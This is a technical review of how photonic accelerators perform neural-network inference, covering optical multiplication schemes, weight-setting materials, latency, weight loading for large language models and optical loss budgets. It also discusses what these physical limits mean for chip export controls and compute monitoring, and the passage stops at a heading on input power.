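# Physical limits of photonic hardware for neural network inference, and what they mean for compute monitoring and export control

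## How photonic accelerators work and why computing hardware is regulated

A photonic accelerator is a processor that does part of a neural network's arithmetic with light and the rest with electronics. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of numbers, which light can do as it travels through suitable optical parts. *Prospects and applications of photonic neural networks* (Huang, Sorger and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Demetri Psaltis and others in the 1980s. It had little practical use then because nobody could integrate and package the optical parts well enough, but it revived once chip factories learned to make large optical circuits in silicon.

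Governments seek to control the chips that run AI. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones, and researchers have proposed using chips, or the physical traces they leave, to monitor where large computations take place. Both approaches were developed for electronic chips. How well they would work for a processor that computes with light depends on what such a processor can physically do, which depends on the arithmetic it has to perform.

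### The arithmetic of inference

Inference means running a trained neural network to get outputs. The network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight (a number set during training), adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the sum. The neuron's output is y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where φ is the activation function and b is a constant offset.

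All the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so their weights form a matrix with one row per neuron. Take a layer of two neurons and leave out the offset. The inputs are 0.8 and 0.4. The first neuron has the weights 0.25 and −0.75, and the second has 0.75 and 0.5:

- First neuron: 0.25 × 0.8 + (−0.75) × 0.4 = 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
- Second neuron: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8

A common activation function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The layer therefore outputs 0 and 0.8, which become the inputs of the next layer. Inference repeats this procedure for each layer of the network.

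The example took four multiply-accumulate steps (MACs), each a multiplication followed by an addition, and two activation steps. Tsakyridis, Moralis-Pegios and colleagues (2023) point out in *Photonic Neural Networks and Optics-informed Deep Learning Fundamentals* that a layer with N inputs and N outputs takes N² MACs but only N activations. When N is 1,000, the layer takes a million MACs and a thousand activations. Huang and colleagues put matrix multiplication at more than 90% of the computation in a deep network. Designers therefore move the multiplication into light first and usually leave the rest to electronics.

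Photonic accelerators cannot omit the activation function. Multiplying by one matrix and then another gives the same result as multiplying once by their product, so a network without activation functions is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, however many layers it has. Fischer, Ay and colleagues note in *Beyond Silicon* (2026) that such a network cannot represent any function that requires a decision boundary.

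Many layers of a large language model multiply inputs by fixed weights, but attention, the mechanism that relates each word in a text to the others, multiplies two matrices that the model has just computed from its input. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this difference because an optical device that is slow to load new weights can handle the fixed layers and still be useless for attention.

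### Multiplying with light

A photonic accelerator multiplies by passing light of strength x through a part that transmits a fraction w of it, so light of strength wx comes out. It adds by combining several beams, either coherently or incoherently. In coherent designs, the beams come from the same laser and their waves overlap, so their amplitudes add or cancel depending on phase, the position of each wave in its cycle. In incoherent designs, the beams usually have different wavelengths and fall on one photodetector, which registers their total power. An amplitude can represent a negative number, since delaying the wave by half a cycle flips its sign. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude and cannot be negative, so incoherent designs need another way to represent negative numbers.

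*Interferometer meshes.* *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mesh of Mach–Zehnder interferometers the mainstream structure for optical matrix multiplication. *LuxIA* (2025) describes each interferometer as two beam splitters connected by waveguides (channels that guide light across a chip) with programmable phase shifters. Light from two inputs splits, travels along both waveguides and recombines. The phase setting determines how much light leaves through each output. Mathematically, the device rotates a pair of amplitudes, mixing the two numbers without changing their total power. A mesh of N(N−1)/2 interferometers can do the same for N numbers.

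A weight matrix is rarely a pure rotation, but the singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, N stretching factors and another rotation. The chip therefore needs two meshes with a column of attenuators between them, about N² adjustable elements in all. For the two-neuron example, the stretching factors are roughly 0.96 and 0.71, so two interferometers and two attenuators are enough. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) describes an early chip of this family, with 56 interferometers, that performed vowel recognition. The drawback is that no element holds a single weight, so each new matrix needs a new decomposition. Zhu and colleagues report that an ordinary processor takes about 1.5 milliseconds to work out the settings for a 12 × 12 matrix. They conclude that meshes suit fixed weights and cannot be used for attention.

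A microring weight bank sets each weight with a microring, a closed loop of waveguide that sits beside two straight ones and diverts light of one wavelength. Each input travels on its own wavelength, and all the inputs share one waveguide. Each input's ring sends a fraction a of that light's power to one exit and the remaining 1 − a to the other. A photodetector at each exit produces a current, and the circuit subtracts the second current from the first. Tsakyridis and colleagues show that the resulting weight is 2a − 1, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

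The first neuron of the example needs a = 0.625 for its weight of 0.25, and a = 0.125 for its weight of −0.75. The input of 0.8 then divides into 0.5 and 0.3, and the input of 0.4 into 0.05 and 0.35. One detector receives a total of 0.55 and the other 0.65, so the difference is −0.1, the correct result. Here every weight has its own ring, so loading a matrix requires no decomposition. The inputs are still powers, though, and cannot be negative. When inputs and weights can both be negative, the system has to split numbers into positive and negative parts and compute separate products, which Zhu and colleagues estimate takes two to four times the hardware and energy.

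*Crossbars with phase-change cells.* A crossbar is a grid in which inputs enter along the rows, sums leave along the columns, and a cell at each crossing holds one weight. In one common version, the cell contains a phase-change material, which can switch between a glassy and a crystalline state and absorbs a different share of the light in each. Mixtures of the two states give intermediate weights. The material keeps its state without power, so a network whose weights seldom change can hold them using almost no energy. Zhu and colleagues caution that such materials wear out with repeated writing. In coherent crossbars, each cell pairs an attenuator for the size of the weight with a phase shifter for its sign.

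*Free-space optics.* A photonic accelerator can also compute without waveguides, by passing light through a stack of patterned plates. Each point on a plate delays the light by a set amount, and the light then spreads, so each point on the next plate receives a mixture of light from many points on the previous one. Qin, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated photonic computing*, note that the number of elements in each layer of such a diffractive design grows in proportion to N, while a mesh needs a number that grows with N². But N settings cannot specify N² independent weights, so one layer cannot represent an arbitrary matrix. In passive versions, as *Photonic AI* (2026) explains, fabrication fixes the weights permanently, so the device cannot load a new network.

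*Photoelectric multiplication.* Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication*, wanted the scale of free-space optics with weights that could change quickly. They proposed and simulated a design in which the weights arrive as light as well. A pulse of amplitude x meets a pulse of amplitude w at a beam splitter. One output carries the sum of the two and the other carries the difference, each divided by √2. A detector at each output measures power, which is the square of the amplitude, and the circuit subtracts one reading from the other:

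(x + w)²/2 − (x − w)²/2 = 2xw

So the pair of detectors performs the multiplication. The detectors accumulate charge as more pulses arrive, and after N pulses the charge is proportional to the whole weighted sum. For the second neuron in the example, the two pulses contribute 1.2 and 0.4. Their sum, 1.6, is twice the correct answer of 0.8, and a fixed scale factor corrects for that.

The main caveat, which Hamerly and colleagues acknowledge, is that the system has to convert N² weights into light. They address this by using each weight for a whole batch of input vectors. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a batch of one, the system performs a million MACs but has to convert slightly more than a million numbers into or out of light, which gains nothing. With a batch of 100, it performs 100 million MACs for 1.2 million conversions.

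### From memory to light and back

An optical multiplier is one stage in a chain that is mostly electronic. In a system with microrings, for example, digital memory stores the input 0.8 as an integer, such as 204 on a scale from 0 to 255. A digital-to-analog converter turns the integer into a voltage. The voltage drives a modulator, a kind of fast shutter, which lets through 80% of the laser light at that input's wavelength. The light then divides among the neurons and passes through the rings.

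The detectors convert the light into an electric current. At this point 0.8 is no longer a separate number, because its products have been added to those of the other inputs. An amplifier strengthens the current, and an analog-to-digital converter turns it back into an integer. Digital circuits then typically apply the activation function and write the result to memory, where the next layer reads it as input.

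Like the inputs, the weights start in digital memory and usually need converters, which set the rings or phase shifters before the inputs arrive. A layer can easily have more inputs than the optical array. Tsakyridis and colleagues explain that the system then cuts the weight matrix into tiles, feeds them through the array one after another and adds up the partial results. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 4,096 tiles on a 64-by-64 array, each with its own weights to load.

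### Computing with light and carrying data with light

Optical fibres already carry data between machines, and optical links increasingly carry it between chips. These links, called optical interconnects, turn bits into light at one end and recover the same bits at the other, while the electronic chips they join do all the arithmetic. In a photonic accelerator, the light itself multiplies and adds numbers as it passes through the optics.

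Zhu and colleagues regard photonics as established in interconnects and only now expanding into computation. A headline about a "photonic chip" for AI can refer to either use, and the two are easy to confuse because both rely on lasers, modulators, waveguides and detectors. Huang and colleagues describe photonic neural networks as benefiting from components that telecommunications and data centres paid to develop. The two uses can also overlap, as in the communication networks proposed in *The Dual Horizon* (2025), which would do some computing in transit by combining light signals at the nodes where they cross.

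For policy the distinction matters a good deal. An electronic processor with optical links still does its arithmetic in transistors, so a rule that counts a chip's arithmetic operations should apply to it much as before. A photonic accelerator raises the harder question of what to count. (Both points are inferences from how the hardware works.)

### Units

Engineers state optical losses in decibels. The loss is 10 × log₁₀(power in ÷ power out), so a loss of 3 dB leaves about half the light, 10 dB leaves a tenth and 20 dB leaves a hundredth. Losses in a row add, so light that crosses ten components of 1 dB each loses 10 dB. To make up for the loss, the laser needs ten times the power for every additional 10 dB.

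Energy per MAC is the total energy a system uses divided by the number of MACs it performs. The usual units are the picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the femtojoule (a thousandth of a picojoule) and the attojoule (a thousandth of a femtojoule). For an array of size N that runs R times a second, Tsakyridis and colleagues in effect write

energy per MAC = P_in/(N·R) + P_weight/R + P_out/(N·R) + P_laser/(N²·R)

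where P_in and P_out are the power of the circuits for one input and one output, P_weight is the power that holds one weight in place, and P_laser is the laser's power. Larger arrays spread the cost of each input and output over more MACs. They do nothing for the cost of holding the weights, because every weight needs its own element. A heater that draws 12 milliwatts to hold one phase setting, in an array that runs ten billion times a second, adds 1.2 picojoules to every MAC. The same authors take 46 femtojoules as the reference value for a complete 8-bit MAC in a digital circuit, so on these figures the heater alone uses about 25 times as much.

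The other common measure is TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt, which is equivalent to trillions of operations per joule. One MAC counts as two operations, so 1 TOPS/W equals 2 picojoules per MAC. Published values vary widely. Qin and colleagues cite 160 TOPS/W for a diffractive chip, while *A review of emerging trends in photonic deep learning accelerators* (Atwany, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) cites a predicted 5.1 TOPS/W for a 64 × 64 phase-change crossbar. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the spread in such figures to inconsistent accounting, since studies assume different workloads and precisions, and some leave out the laser, the converters or the control circuits. Comparing the efficiency of two designs therefore requires knowing what each figure assumes and includes.

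### Why states control chips

The basic case for governing AI through its hardware is that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes that anyone can copy the other three at almost no cost, whereas only one party can use a chip at a time. Officials can count chips and measure their performance, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Large AI systems need thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power and are hard to hide. Few firms can supply these chips. At the time of the study, TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of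 AI chip. The argument covers inference as well as training, since most AI computing power goes into running models that already exist.

Export control uses these properties to deny access. The US rules of October 2022, updated a year later, barred selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software China would need to make its own competitive chips. Hardware-based monitoring aims instead to establish where computation happens, how much there is and what kind it is. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, ways to check what a data centre is running without exposing its owner's secrets, and enforcement ideas such as physical limits on how chips connect to one another. They stress that many of these proposals remain untested, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. They also list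 hardware progress as one of the things that could weaken such policies, and recommend that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control.

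## Response time

How fast a photonic accelerator runs a neural network depends on how quickly light crosses the optics, how quickly the inputs and weights can change, and how much time the electronics need before and after the optical step. These times range from picoseconds to seconds. Photonic accelerators are often said to compute at the speed of light, which is a fair description only of how quickly light crosses the optics. *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* (Dushaq, Tamalampudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for optical matrix multiplication.

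### Transit time, input rate, weight changes and latency

Transit time is the time light spends in the optics. In a waveguide, it equals the length times the group index (the factor by which the waveguide slows a pulse of light), divided by the speed of light in a vacuum. At a group index of 4, typical of silicon, light travels 1 cm in 0.01 m × 4 ÷ (3 × 10⁸ m/s), or about 133 picoseconds. Catalá-Lahoz, Rausell-Campo and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Non-Volatile Barium Titanate Field Programmable Photonic Gate Array*, report a delay of 12.73 picoseconds for each 950-micrometre unit of their programmable chip, which implies a group index of almost exactly 4.

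Larger arrays have longer transit times. In the usual rectangular mesh, light crosses as many interferometers as there are inputs, and a general matrix needs two meshes. For 256 inputs, light would cross 512 interferometers. With interferometers of this size, the path would be about half a metre long, and light would take about 6.5 nanoseconds to travel it.

The input rate is how often the system can feed new numbers into the optics. *Silicon photonic modulator circuit with programmable intensity and phase modulation response* (2025) describes a fabrication platform that offers modulators with bandwidths of 30 to 50 GHz, fast enough to change an input tens of billions of times a second. New inputs can enter before the previous ones have left, so a long transit time delays each result without reducing the number of results per second.

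Some designs have much slower inputs. The chip in *Programmable Photonic Circuit for Optical Logic Operations and 2-Bit Decoding* (2025) uses heaters to encode its inputs, and its output takes about 110 microseconds to rise, nearly a million times as long as light takes to cross 1 cm of waveguide. Free-space systems often display their inputs on a liquid-crystal panel or an array of tiny mirrors. According to *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), the panels typically update less than a thousand times a second, and the mirrors update tens of thousands of times a second.

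The time to change a weight depends mostly on the material that holds it, and ranges from under a nanosecond to several seconds.

End-to-end latency is the time between data arriving and the system delivering a result. *PISim* (2026), which presents a simulator for photonic inference, calculates separate times for loading the weights, for the light's transit and the detectors' response, and for digitizing the outputs. It calls quoting only the optical rate "a central pitfall". That rate would be 7.5 billion matrix products a second for 1 cm of waveguide, but when the stages overlap, the slowest one sets the rate for the whole system. Overlapping does not shorten the wait for a single result, which has to pass through every stage before the next layer can use it.

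*LightCode* (2025) simulated language model inference on a system that could send each matrix product to either a graphics processor or a photonic unit. The configurations with the lowest latency often kept the matrix products on the graphics processor. Under the simulation's hardware assumptions, moving them to the photonic unit saved a lot of energy but did not reduce latency.

### How materials set a weight

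Most adjustable weights work by changing a material's refractive index, which determines how fast light travels through it. This shifts the light's phase, and an interferometer or a ring turns the phase shift into a change in transmission. The response time depends on what changes the index.

The simplest way to delay the light is to heat the waveguide. *Design Considerations for Phase Modulation in Testable Photonic Systems and Co-packaged Optics* (2026) reports that silicon's refractive index changes by 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per kelvin. At a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, a heater 100 micrometres long must therefore warm the waveguide by about 43 kelvin to delay the light by half a cycle. Trenches around the heater keep the heat in, which saves power but slows the cooling. In a comparison by Catalá-Lahoz and colleagues, a heater without trenches responds in 2.69 microseconds and draws about 25 milliwatts,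 while one with trenches takes 100 microseconds and draws 1.3 milliwatts. *Noise in analog programmable-photonic computation* (2026) reports a similar power, 1.35 milliwatts, for heaters on suspended waveguides.

Free carriers, the mobile charges in a semiconductor, also change its refractive index. A silicon diode can add or remove them in about a nanosecond, but current has to flow for as long as the diode holds the weight. Akazawa, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralow-power, high-speed programmable Si photonic circuits with InGaAsP membrane*, instead made a capacitor by bonding a thin semiconductor membrane to a silicon waveguide with an insulator between them. A voltage gathers electrons at the insulator, and almost no current leaks through. The device switches in 555 picoseconds and holds a half-cycle phase shift with 28.9 femtowatts, more than ten orders of magnitude less power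 than a heater uses.

Loading a matrix can be slow even when each element switches quickly. When Akazawa and colleagues programmed 50 random matrices into a four-input circuit, they had to run an optimization algorithm to find the right voltages for each matrix, because small fabrication errors had shifted the phases. This search is another reason meshes do not suit matrices that change with every input.

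In some crystals, an electric field directly changes the refractive index, which is called the Pockels effect. Lithium niobate responds in about 180 picoseconds. The effect is much stronger in barium titanate, but the device that Catalá-Lahoz and colleagues built with it took about 80 nanoseconds, perhaps because the field in the material takes time to respond.

Lithium niobate is excellent for inputs, whose voltages change constantly, but performs poorly under the steady voltage that a fixed weight requires. In *Hysteresis and trap emission in dc-biased integrated lithium niobate electro-optic modulators*, Yeh, Xin and colleagues (2026) held a device at 30 volts for 36 hours, and its response became 4.5 times weaker. They attribute this at least partly to charges trapped near the electrodes. Left alone, the device took three weeks to recover fully. Applying a gradually increasing reverse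 voltage for an hour restored the response, but it then weakened faster than it had the first time. *Materials for Quantum Information Science* (2026) notes that lithium tantalate devices drift less, for reasons that remain unclear.

Phase-change cells also use heat, but the heat rearranges their atoms. A short, intense pulse melts the material, which then cools too quickly to crystallize and becomes glassy. A longer, gentler pulse gives the atoms time to form crystals. The slower of the two steps limits how quickly a system can load arbitrary weights. *High-Endurance, Low-loss Sb2Se3 Optical Switches on Silicon Nitride using Transparent Conductive Heaters* (Yu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports using 20-microsecond pulses to make antimony selenide glassy and 600-microsecond pulses to crystallize it. *Increased endurance of nonvolatile photonics enabled by nanostructured phase-change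 materials* (Dutta, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports needing 400 nanoseconds for the glassy state and 1.5 milliseconds for crystallization, although the crystallizing pulse could be shortened to about 80 microseconds after a few thousand cycles.

Design studies may assume much faster cells. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) gives a programming time of 10 to 100 nanoseconds. The fastest phase-change device in a comparison by Yu and colleagues comes close, at 50 and 200 nanoseconds, but its reported endurance is only 100 cycles.

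Phase-change cells wear with every cycle. According to Dutta, Tang and colleagues, the film can peel off, pull apart or separate into its elements. They divided it into small islands, which reduces stress and limits how far atoms can travel, and reached more than 100 million cycles. Yu and colleagues reached 140 million before the heater failed. Both results far exceed the 1,000 to 100,000 cycles that *Low-loss phase-change material based programmable mode converter for photonic computing* (2026) gives as typical of antimony selenide. The same paper gives a billion to a trillion cycles for GST, an older phase-change material. That figure probably comes from electronic memory, since Dutta, Tang and colleagues put the endurance of photonic devices with such materials at about 100,000 cycles.

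Liquid crystals contain rod-shaped molecules that turn in an electric field, and their refractive index depends on which way the molecules point. Holding the molecules in place takes very little power, but turning them is slow. *Near-visible low power tuning of nematic-liquid crystal integrated silicon nitride ring resonator* (Dutta, Ferraro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the device took about 1 millisecond to respond to a voltage and about 4 seconds to return to its original state.

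Large liquid-crystal panels also respond slowly. The panel in *Parallel Omnidirectional Atom Rearrangement with Dynamic Holograms* (2026), which moves atoms with patterns of light, completes 63% of a change in 1.6 milliseconds, its time constant, and would take about 9 milliseconds to complete all but 1/256 of it. The optical computer in *Spatially multiplexed opto-electronic Ising machine with single-shot parallel readout of 100,000 spins* (2026) waits 100 milliseconds after each new pattern, although a shorter wait would often be enough because most updates are small.

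| Method | Time to change | Power to hold a half-cycle shift | Without power | Endurance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater, no trenches | 2.69 µs | about 25 mW | lost | – | Catalá-Lahoz and colleagues |
| Heater, with trenches | 100 µs | 1.3 mW | lost | – | Catalá-Lahoz and colleagues |
| Free carriers, silicon diode | 1.2 ns | 6.24 mW | lost | – | Akazawa and colleagues |
| Free carriers, capacitor | 0.56 ns | 28.9 fW | lost | – | Akazawa and colleagues |
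| Pockels effect, lithium niobate | 0.18 ns | 0.8 nW | lost | drifts under steady voltage | Akazawa and colleagues |
| Pockels effect, barium titanate | about 80 ns | 560 nW | lost | – | Catalá-Lahoz and colleagues |
| Ferroelectric domains, barium titanate | about 60 µs, plus erasing | none | kept; 1.2 minutes per level tested | 600 changes tested | Catalá-Lahoz and colleagues |
| Phase change, antimony selenide | 20 µs and 600 µs | none | kept | 140 million cycles | Yu and colleagues |
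| Phase change, antimony selenide islands | 0.4 µs and 1.5 ms (later 80 µs) | none | kept | over 100 million cycles | Dutta, Tang and colleagues |
| Liquid crystal on a ring | about 1 ms and 4 s | 2.1 nW (full cycle) | fades over seconds | – | Dutta, Ferraro and colleagues |

### Fast weights and lasting weights

All the weights in the table that can be changed within a few nanoseconds are lost when the power goes off, while those that persist without power take microseconds or milliseconds to write. *Photonics for artificial intelligence and neuromorphic computing* (Shastri, Tait and colleagues, 2020) already noted that optical memories usually cannot be read and written at high frequencies.

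The trade-off arises from the energy barrier that preserves a weight by stopping the material from slipping back into its earlier state at room temperature. Writing a new weight means pushing the material over that barrier, which takes heat, a strong field or time.

Barium titanate can work in either mode. A voltage shifts its refractive index in about 80 nanoseconds, and the shift lasts only while the voltage is applied. A pulse train of about 60 microseconds can instead reorient its ferroelectric domains, small regions that each have their own electric polarization, and the new arrangement remains. However, the result depends on what the device stored before, so Catalá-Lahoz and colleagues first erased the old state with a fading alternating field for two seconds, then reset the device with 10,000 pulses. This let them reliably write 16 levels. They demonstrated lasting weights only in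 individual units and ran the full chip in the fast mode, because they had only one pulse source and would have had to connect it to each unit by hand.

The trade-off is a pattern among current devices, with exceptions. The comparison by Yu and colleagues includes a magneto-optic device that switches in 1 nanosecond, keeps its state without power and lasts for 2.4 billion cycles. But rewriting it every nanosecond would use up those cycles in 2.4 seconds.

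For many uses, writing weights slowly does little harm. Dushaq and colleagues consider it acceptable for inference on devices outside data centres, where weights seldom change. A phase-change cell that lasts 140 million cycles could change once a minute for more than 250 years. Passive diffractive plates, like those in *Photonic AI*, need no weight loading. Large language models are much less suited to slow writing because they have far more weights than one optical array can hold.

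### Loading a 70-billion-parameter model

A dense language model uses all its weights to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. An array with 256 inputs and 256 outputs holds 65,536 weights, so a dense model with 70 billion weights needs 70 billion ÷ 65,536, or about 1.07 million, weight loads per token. If each load takes 10 microseconds, which is realistic for heaters, loading takes about 10.7 seconds per token. If each load takes 1 nanosecond, the total is about 1.1 milliseconds.

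At 10 billion inputs a second, the array takes 0.1 nanoseconds to compute with each set of weights, or about 0.1 milliseconds for the whole model. An array with heaters would therefore compute for about 0.001% of the time, and its weights would be settling for the rest.

Even 1.1 milliseconds is optimistic, because it assumes that the system can set all 65,536 weights at once. *PISim* accounts for the number of programming channels in a system. With 256 channels, each load would take 256 steps, and the pass would take about 0.27 seconds. At 8 bits per weight, loading the whole model in 1.1 milliseconds would also require reading about 65 terabytes a second from memory.

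Phase-change cells are even less suitable. At 600 microseconds a load, one pass would take about 11 minutes. If every load rewrote every cell, the array would use up its 140 million cycles and wear out within about a day, after 131 passes producing one token each.

Reloading works much better when there are only a few sets of weights. *PRISM* (2026) proposes a photonic device that selects the relevant parts of a long text for a language model. The device would cycle four to eight sets of weights through one lithium niobate array, taking an estimated 80 nanoseconds in total for eight sets. With heaters, eight loads at 10 microseconds each would take 80 microseconds, a thousand times as long.

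### Batches, more arrays and streamed weights

Batching is one way to reduce the time spent loading weights per input. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) uses it with a 16 × 16 array. The number of weight loads doesn't depend on the batch size, but the number of matrix products grows with it.

For the 70-billion-parameter model with heaters, a batch of 1,000 inputs would need 10.7 seconds for loading weights and 0.1 seconds for computing, or about 93 tokens a second across the batch. But each user would wait almost 11 seconds for every token, since the model cannot start a token until it has finished the previous one. The batch would have to reach 100,000 inputs before computing took as long as loading, or 10 inputs if each load took 1 nanosecond. Batching with weights that load slowly therefore suits jobs where all the inputs are available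 in advance, such as reading a long document, better than conversation.

Another option is to build more arrays. With about 1.07 million of them, every weight could have its own optical element and the system would never need to reload. Heaters that drew 1.3 milliwatts each would use 91 megawatts to hold the weights. Phase-change cells would need no holding power, and the capacitor devices of Akazawa and colleagues would need about 1.5 milliwatts in total. Size is a harder problem than power. PRISM estimates that 8,192 microrings fit on a chip of 5 × 5 millimetres, and at that density 70 billion would cover about 214 square metres. As a compromise, a thousand arrays with heaters could cut the loading time from 10.7 seconds to about 11 milliseconds if they loaded simultaneously.

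The third option is to stream the weights as light, as in the design by Hamerly and colleagues. *Analog Photonics Computing for Information Processing, Inference and Optimisation* (Stroev and Berloff, 2023) notes that the number of optical components in this design grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. With 256 weight modulators each sending 10 billion values a second, a pass through the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 27 milliseconds, and the memory would have to supply 2.56 terabytes a second throughout. Sharing one stream across a batch would require more detectors. Streaming avoids the wait for a material to settle into a new state, but adds the delay of reading from memory, which *LightCode* also identifies as a critical bottleneck in language-model inference.

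## Transparency and loss

The 256-input arrays in the previous section can compute only if enough of the laser's light reaches the detectors. Every component along the path removes some light. In a mesh, the light passes through more components as the array gets larger, so loss limits the array's size.

### Where the light goes

Absorption turns light into heat and depends on the material, the wavelength and any dopants (atoms added to make a semiconductor conduct). Scattering deflects light out of the waveguide, mostly because the etched walls are slightly rough, so it depends mainly on fabrication. Measurements of a finished waveguide usually combine the two into one figure for loss per centimetre. Zayets, Heinsalu and Noriki (2026) measured 1.15 dB per centimetre in a silicon waveguide of a standard commercial size, 430 by 220 nanometres, in *Peculiarities Of High-Speed Dynamics Of Two-Photon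 Absorption In Si Nanowire Waveguides*.

Coupling loss occurs where light enters or leaves the chip, because the beam in a fibre is much wider than the beam in a waveguide. The amount lost depends on design and alignment. Zayets and colleagues lost 2.2 dB at each end of their chip. *Scaling Up Silicon Photonic-based Accelerators* (Al-Qadasi, Chrostowski and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 0.6 to 3 dB for different coupling methods.

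Splitting loss comes from the design alone and occurs even when all the light reaches the outputs. An input that has to reach N outputs divides into N parts, so each output receives at most 1/N of the input power, a loss of at least 10 × log₁₀ N dB. With 64 outputs, that is about 18 dB. Real splitters each lose another 0.01 to 0.5 dB.

Insertion loss is everything a component removes, whatever the cause. A loss budget adds up all the losses between laser and detector. For a 64-input microring bank, the figures that Al-Qadasi and colleagues assume give the following budget:

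| Step | Loss | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Laser to chip | 1.6 dB | design and alignment |
| Ring that encodes the input | 4 dB | design and material |
| Passing 63 other input rings and 63 other weight rings | 1.3 dB | design |
| Waveguide beside the rings | 0.4 dB | scattering and absorption |
| Division among 64 outputs | 18.1 dB | design |
| Total | 25.4 dB | |

A 10-milliwatt laser input reaches each output as about 29 microwatts. Al-Qadasi and colleagues allow another 4.8 dB for crosstalk, laser fluctuations and other imperfections.

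### How loss grows with array size

Losses in decibels add along a path because the transmitted fractions multiply, so the required laser power grows exponentially with the number of components.

*Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* gives a loss of 0.2 to 0.5 dB for each interferometer in a mesh. Even at 0.2 dB, light that crosses 64 interferometers loses 12.8 dB, and compensating for that takes 19 times the laser power. Crossing 256 interferometers loses 51.2 dB, which takes about 130,000 times the power.

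A general matrix needs two meshes. In *Coherent photonic crossbar as a universal linear operator*, Giamougiannis, Tsakyridis and colleagues (2022) calculate that, with N inputs, light on the longest path through the two meshes crosses 2N + 1 interferometers, including the attenuator between them, and also incurs splitting loss. At 0.2 dB per interferometer, the total loss, including splitting, is 43.9 dB for 64 inputs and 126.7 dB for 256. The laser would have to supply about 4.7 megawatts to deliver one microwatt through the 256-input version.

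Loss in a mesh also distorts the matrix. With 64 inputs, the shortest path crosses 65 interferometers and the longest crosses 129, a difference of 12.8 dB. Some products therefore arrive too weak relative to others, and Giamougiannis and colleagues point out that no adjustment at the outputs can correct this. Designers can add dummy interferometers to the short paths, but then every path loses as much as the longest.

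In a crossbar, light passes through only one weight cell, and the loss comes from splitting the light and merging it again. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) gives the transmission of an incoherent crossbar as 1/N². One factor of 1/N comes from splitting each input among N columns. The other comes from passive couplers, which lose most of the light when they merge N mutually incoherent beams into one waveguide.

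The coherent crossbar of Giamougiannis and colleagues merges its beams in phase, which avoids most of that waste. With 64 inputs and 0.2 dB per cell, it would lose about 27 dB. But their equations give a loss of about 73 dB for 256 inputs, because light for the last column must first pass through a coupler and six waveguide crossings at each of the 255 columns before it. The assumed losses are only 0.1 dB per coupler and 0.02 dB per crossing, but they add up over 255 columns.

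A free-space system avoids this growth because light crosses the same few plates or lenses however many inputs there are. It still has a splitting loss of at least 10 × log₁₀ N dB when every input has to reach every output. This minimum follows from the geometry and assumes that the optics capture all the light. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues consider free-space optics naturally suited to large matrices but harder than integrated chips to manufacture at scale.

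| Design | Loss in dB | 64 inputs | 256 inputs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mesh, without splitting | 0.2N | 12.8 | 51.2 | 0.2 dB per interferometer |
| Two meshes, longest path | 10 log₁₀ N + 0.2(2N + 1) | 43.9 | 126.7 | Giamougiannis and colleagues |
| Incoherent crossbar | 20 log₁₀ N | 36.1 | 48.2 | Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues |
| Coherent crossbar | calculated column by column | about 27 | about 73 | Giamougiannis and colleagues |
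| Microring bank | about 10 log₁₀ N + 0.026N | 19.7 | 30.7 | Al-Qadasi and colleagues |
| Free space, splitting only | 10 log₁₀ N | 18.1 | 24.1 | geometry |

The microring bank seems to perform well on loss, but a ring can separate only a limited number of wavelengths. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues conclude that the bank cannot operate fast with around 100 or more inputs.

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues argue that meshes scale better than crossbars, while Giamougiannis and colleagues, two of whom worked at the photonics company Celestial AI, argue the opposite. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions. The first group compares an incoherent crossbar with a mesh whose longest path has N + 1 splitters that each lose only 0.23 dB. The second group compares a coherent crossbar with a pair of meshes, and considers interferometers that lose as much as 2 dB.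 For 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 arrays, the second group finds that the meshes lose less than the crossbar only when each interferometer loses under 0.15 dB.

The case for very large meshes is weak in both analyses. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues list sizes of up to 800 × 800, but by their own formula a mesh that large would lose about 213 dB at 0.23 dB per splitter, so it would need far better splitters than the ones they cite. Al-Qadasi and colleagues find a limit of about 35 × 35 for meshes and 85 × 85 for microrings, even for one-bit signals at 10 billion samples a second.

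*Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* builds everything from much smaller units, at 4 × 4. It puts the practical loss budget at 15 to 20 dB without amplification and argues that a 16 × 16 mesh would exceed it. But the losses it gives for that mesh, 6.5 dB in the interferometers and 12 dB from splitting, total 18.5 dB, which is within that range, so loss alone does not rule out a 16 × 16 mesh.

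### Limits on input power

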